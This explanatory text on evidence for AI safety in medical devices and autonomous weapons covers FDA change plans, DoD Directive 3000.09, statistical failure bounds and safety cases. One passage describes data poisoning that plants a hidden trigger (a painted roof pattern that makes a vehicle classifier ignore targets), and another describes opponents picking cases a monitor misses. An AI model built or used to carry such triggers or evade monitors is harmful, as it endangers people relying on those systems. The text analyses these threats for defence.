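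Developers usually want to retrain a model when they get more scans. In 2022, Congress let the FDA approve certain future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's final guidance from December 2024 describes the plan's three parts.

1. The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, such as retraining the model for a new type of scanner.
2. A protocol sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results that an updated model must achieve before release.
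3. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they interact.

If the manufacturer follows the plan, it can release the updates without a new application, but a change outside the plan may need one. Without this arrangement, a company might leave a known weakness in place to avoid another review. The FDA is therefore approving a procedure for producing models as well as one particular model.

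Such a procedure is harder to analyze statistically than a single test. Suppose a slightly unacceptable model has a 5 percent chance of passing the update test by luck. If a company tests 20 such models on separate sets of scans, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. To keep the total risk at 5 percent, each test would have to limit the chance of a lucky pass to 0.25 percent, which requires more scans or a larger safety margin. Reusing the same scans for every update creates another problem, because developers gradually adapt their models to those scans.

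### What the Pentagon requires before a weapon is used

The main American rule for autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which aims to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It defines these weapons as ones that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2023).

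The directive requires rigorous verification of hardware and software, and realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt. According to an official summary by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), a weapon must have shown appropriate performance, reliability and effectiveness under realistic conditions. It must keep its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. After a change to the system, testers must check that its safety features still work. Senior officials review each weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt.

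Unlike the aviation rules, the directive sets no maximum failure rate, so the reviewers have to decide what counts as "appropriate" for each weapon. They can accept more risk from a missile defence system under attack than from a patrol drone over a city, but nobody can compare a proved or measured bound with a fixed standard.

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean that a person approves every shot. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that the earlier version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The weapon-release rule in our drone example, that an officer must confirm every target, is therefore stricter than the directive.

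The definition also leaves out software that influences a strike without firing anything. If the vehicle classifier only marks targets on a map, it is not a weapon under the directive, even if officers accept every mark. CSIS's more recent *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. The choice affects safety because software outside the definition doesn't have to pass the directive's tests.

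A newer version may replace these 2023 requirements. On 5 June 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. In a letter a week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent operational testing office by about half in 2025.

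NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of targeting doctrine that envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The change matters for the failure calculation because someone who only monitors has to notice an error in time, whereas a person who must start each action can prevent one by doing nothing.

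### Faster approval and what it costs in evidence

A memo that Hegseth signed in September 2026 shows how the department weighs evidence against speed. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it covers counter-drone systems, whether or not they use machine learning. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. One part of the military must accept another's test results when both face the same threat, and officials will issue interim approvals when testing suggests the risk is low or manageable.

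Counting delay as a risk is reasonable, because a base without defences may lose people while it waits for better evidence. A time-limited approval can also fit the statistics well. By the 3/n rule, 300 independent trials without a failure put the failure rate below 1 percent. If the system is then approved for 50 uses, they should produce at most half a failure on average, and their results add evidence for the next decision.

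Reusing test results is riskier. A drone detector may face the same type of drone at a desert base and at a port, but the port has gulls, cranes and ships' radars, so the distribution of images is different. A sensible rule would accept the old results for the parts of the operating domain that both places share and require new tests for the rest.

The department is stricter about code that AI writes. Under rules that took effect in September 2026, developers must treat such code as unverified input, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and developers must record which models they used. The reviewer checks the code instead of the model that wrote it, but can miss errors that a proof checker would catch.

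### Why statistical guarantees are weaker in war

The figure of 15 classifier failures in 10,000 uses is based on 1 percent of uses falling outside the operating domain. If fighting moves to new terrain and that share rises to 30 percent, the same formula gives about 157 failures, even though the classifier and the monitor haven't changed.

An opponent can do more damage by choosing cases that the monitor misses. If 30 percent of uses were outside cases, and the monitor missed all of them, a failure rate of one half would produce about 1,500 failures in 10,000 uses. Testers measured the 10 percent miss rate under conditions they chose, so it is very weak evidence of how the monitor would perform under conditions that an enemy chose after studying it. As Human Rights Watch notes, the directive's list of possible causes of failure includes enemy actions such as jamming, spoofing, decoys and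 infiltration of the supply chain.

Secrecy makes the evidence worse. Armies keep some radar and radio settings unused in peacetime so that opponents can't prepare for them, so no test set contains them. Classification also limits who can examine the data and repeat the tests. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the directive's review. The National Academies recommend disclosing test methods, data and continuing performance records so that outsiders can judge the risks. A secret programme has good reasons to hide a weapon's weaknesses from an enemy, so it has to find some substitute for disclosure, such as independent reviewers with security clearances.

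Military data are also scarce. Thirty live firings of a missile without a failure show only that its failure rate is below about 10 percent. Simulations can provide millions more cases, but only real firings can test how closely the simulator matches reality.

### The evidence that defence agencies say they lack

DARPA's 2026 research plan, *AI Forge*, proposes evidence to replace today's static benchmarks. The plan draws on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and AI chiefs from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. Most of the proposed evidence would help with some part of the failure calculation.

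| Missing evidence | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Tests that predict performance in realistic, changing conditions | The failure rate inside the operating domain |
| Estimates of rare but catastrophic failures | Whether that rate hides a few very harmful cases |
| Ways to distinguish harmless shifts in data from deliberate manipulation | Whether an enemy is pushing the system outside its domain |
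| Credible measures of performance under adaptive attack | How often defences fail against an opponent who studies them |
| A record of exactly what is running and what has changed | Whether old test results still apply |
| Secure limits on what an AI agent can do | The damage that remains possible when the model fails |

DARPA considers it probably impossible to guarantee the integrity of the internet-scale data used to train general-purpose models, and warns that a very small number of manipulated files could create a hidden trigger. For example, a pattern painted on a roof could make the classifier ignore every vehicle beside it. Ordinary test images wouldn't contain the pattern, so the trigger would not make 3,000 successes in a row any less likely, but the enemy could paint the pattern on every depot. The plan calls for methods that bound how much any suspect part of the data can influence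 a model. Such a bound would not require anyone to find the manipulated files.

The plan also states that the benefits of systems that keep learning during operations outweigh the risks. This conflicts with the aviation authorities' caution and goes further than the FDA's preapproved changes. An army whose opponent changes tactics every week has a strong reason to want such systems, but each update makes earlier tests weaker evidence about the current system and gives the opponent another chance to insert bad data. Of the items in the table, containment is closest to what theory can already deliver, because proofs work best on ordinary software.

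### Safety cases and false confidence

Since no single piece of evidence is enough, engineers in many industries write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. The National Academies give the example of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires every claim to be supported by evidence and reasoning. A short safety case for the vehicle classifier might look like this.

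1. **Main claim:** over desert in daylight, the system fails in at most 20 of 10,000 uses.
2. **Proof:** the software sends an image to an analyst whenever the monitor raises an alarm.
3. **Tests:** the classifier made no mistakes on 3,000 independent images, and the monitor missed 6 of 60 images from outside the domain.
4. **Judgement:** the test images resemble those in use, the 60 outside images cover the important conditions, and the analysts' errors are rare enough to ignore.

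Writing the argument down shows that its weakest part is the assumption about the analysts, which the Pentagon's figures contradict. It also shows how uncertainty adds up. If the bounds on the classifier and the monitor each hold with 95 percent confidence, we can be only 90 percent confident that both hold. With ten such bounds, our confidence that all of them hold could be as low as 50 percent.

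Critics object that a formal result can make the whole argument look stronger than it is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) give a mathematical version in *Probing the Improbable*. The probability of failure has two parts, one for the case in which the argument is sound and one for the case in which it is flawed:

P(failure) = P(failure | sound) × P(sound) + P(failure | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a proof shows that a system fails once in a billion hours, but there is a 1 percent chance that one of its assumptions is false, in which case the system fails once in a thousand hours. The overall probability of failure is then about one in 100,000 per hour, ten thousand times the proven rate. To justify a claim near one in a billion, the chance of such a flaw would have to be around one in a million, and few people could honestly claim that much confidence in a description of the real world.

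This is a good reason to distrust extremely low numbers, but the proof is still useful because it rules out some causes of failure, so engineers can spend their time testing its assumptions. In the example, reducing the chance of a flawed assumption from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would cut the system's calculated risk almost tenfold, while a stronger proof would barely change it.

A safety case can also fail because the people writing it have already decided that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who produced the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. They had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for more than 30 years, and they had left many hazards unresolved.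 He recommended renaming such documents "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of collecting evidence for a conclusion they already believed.
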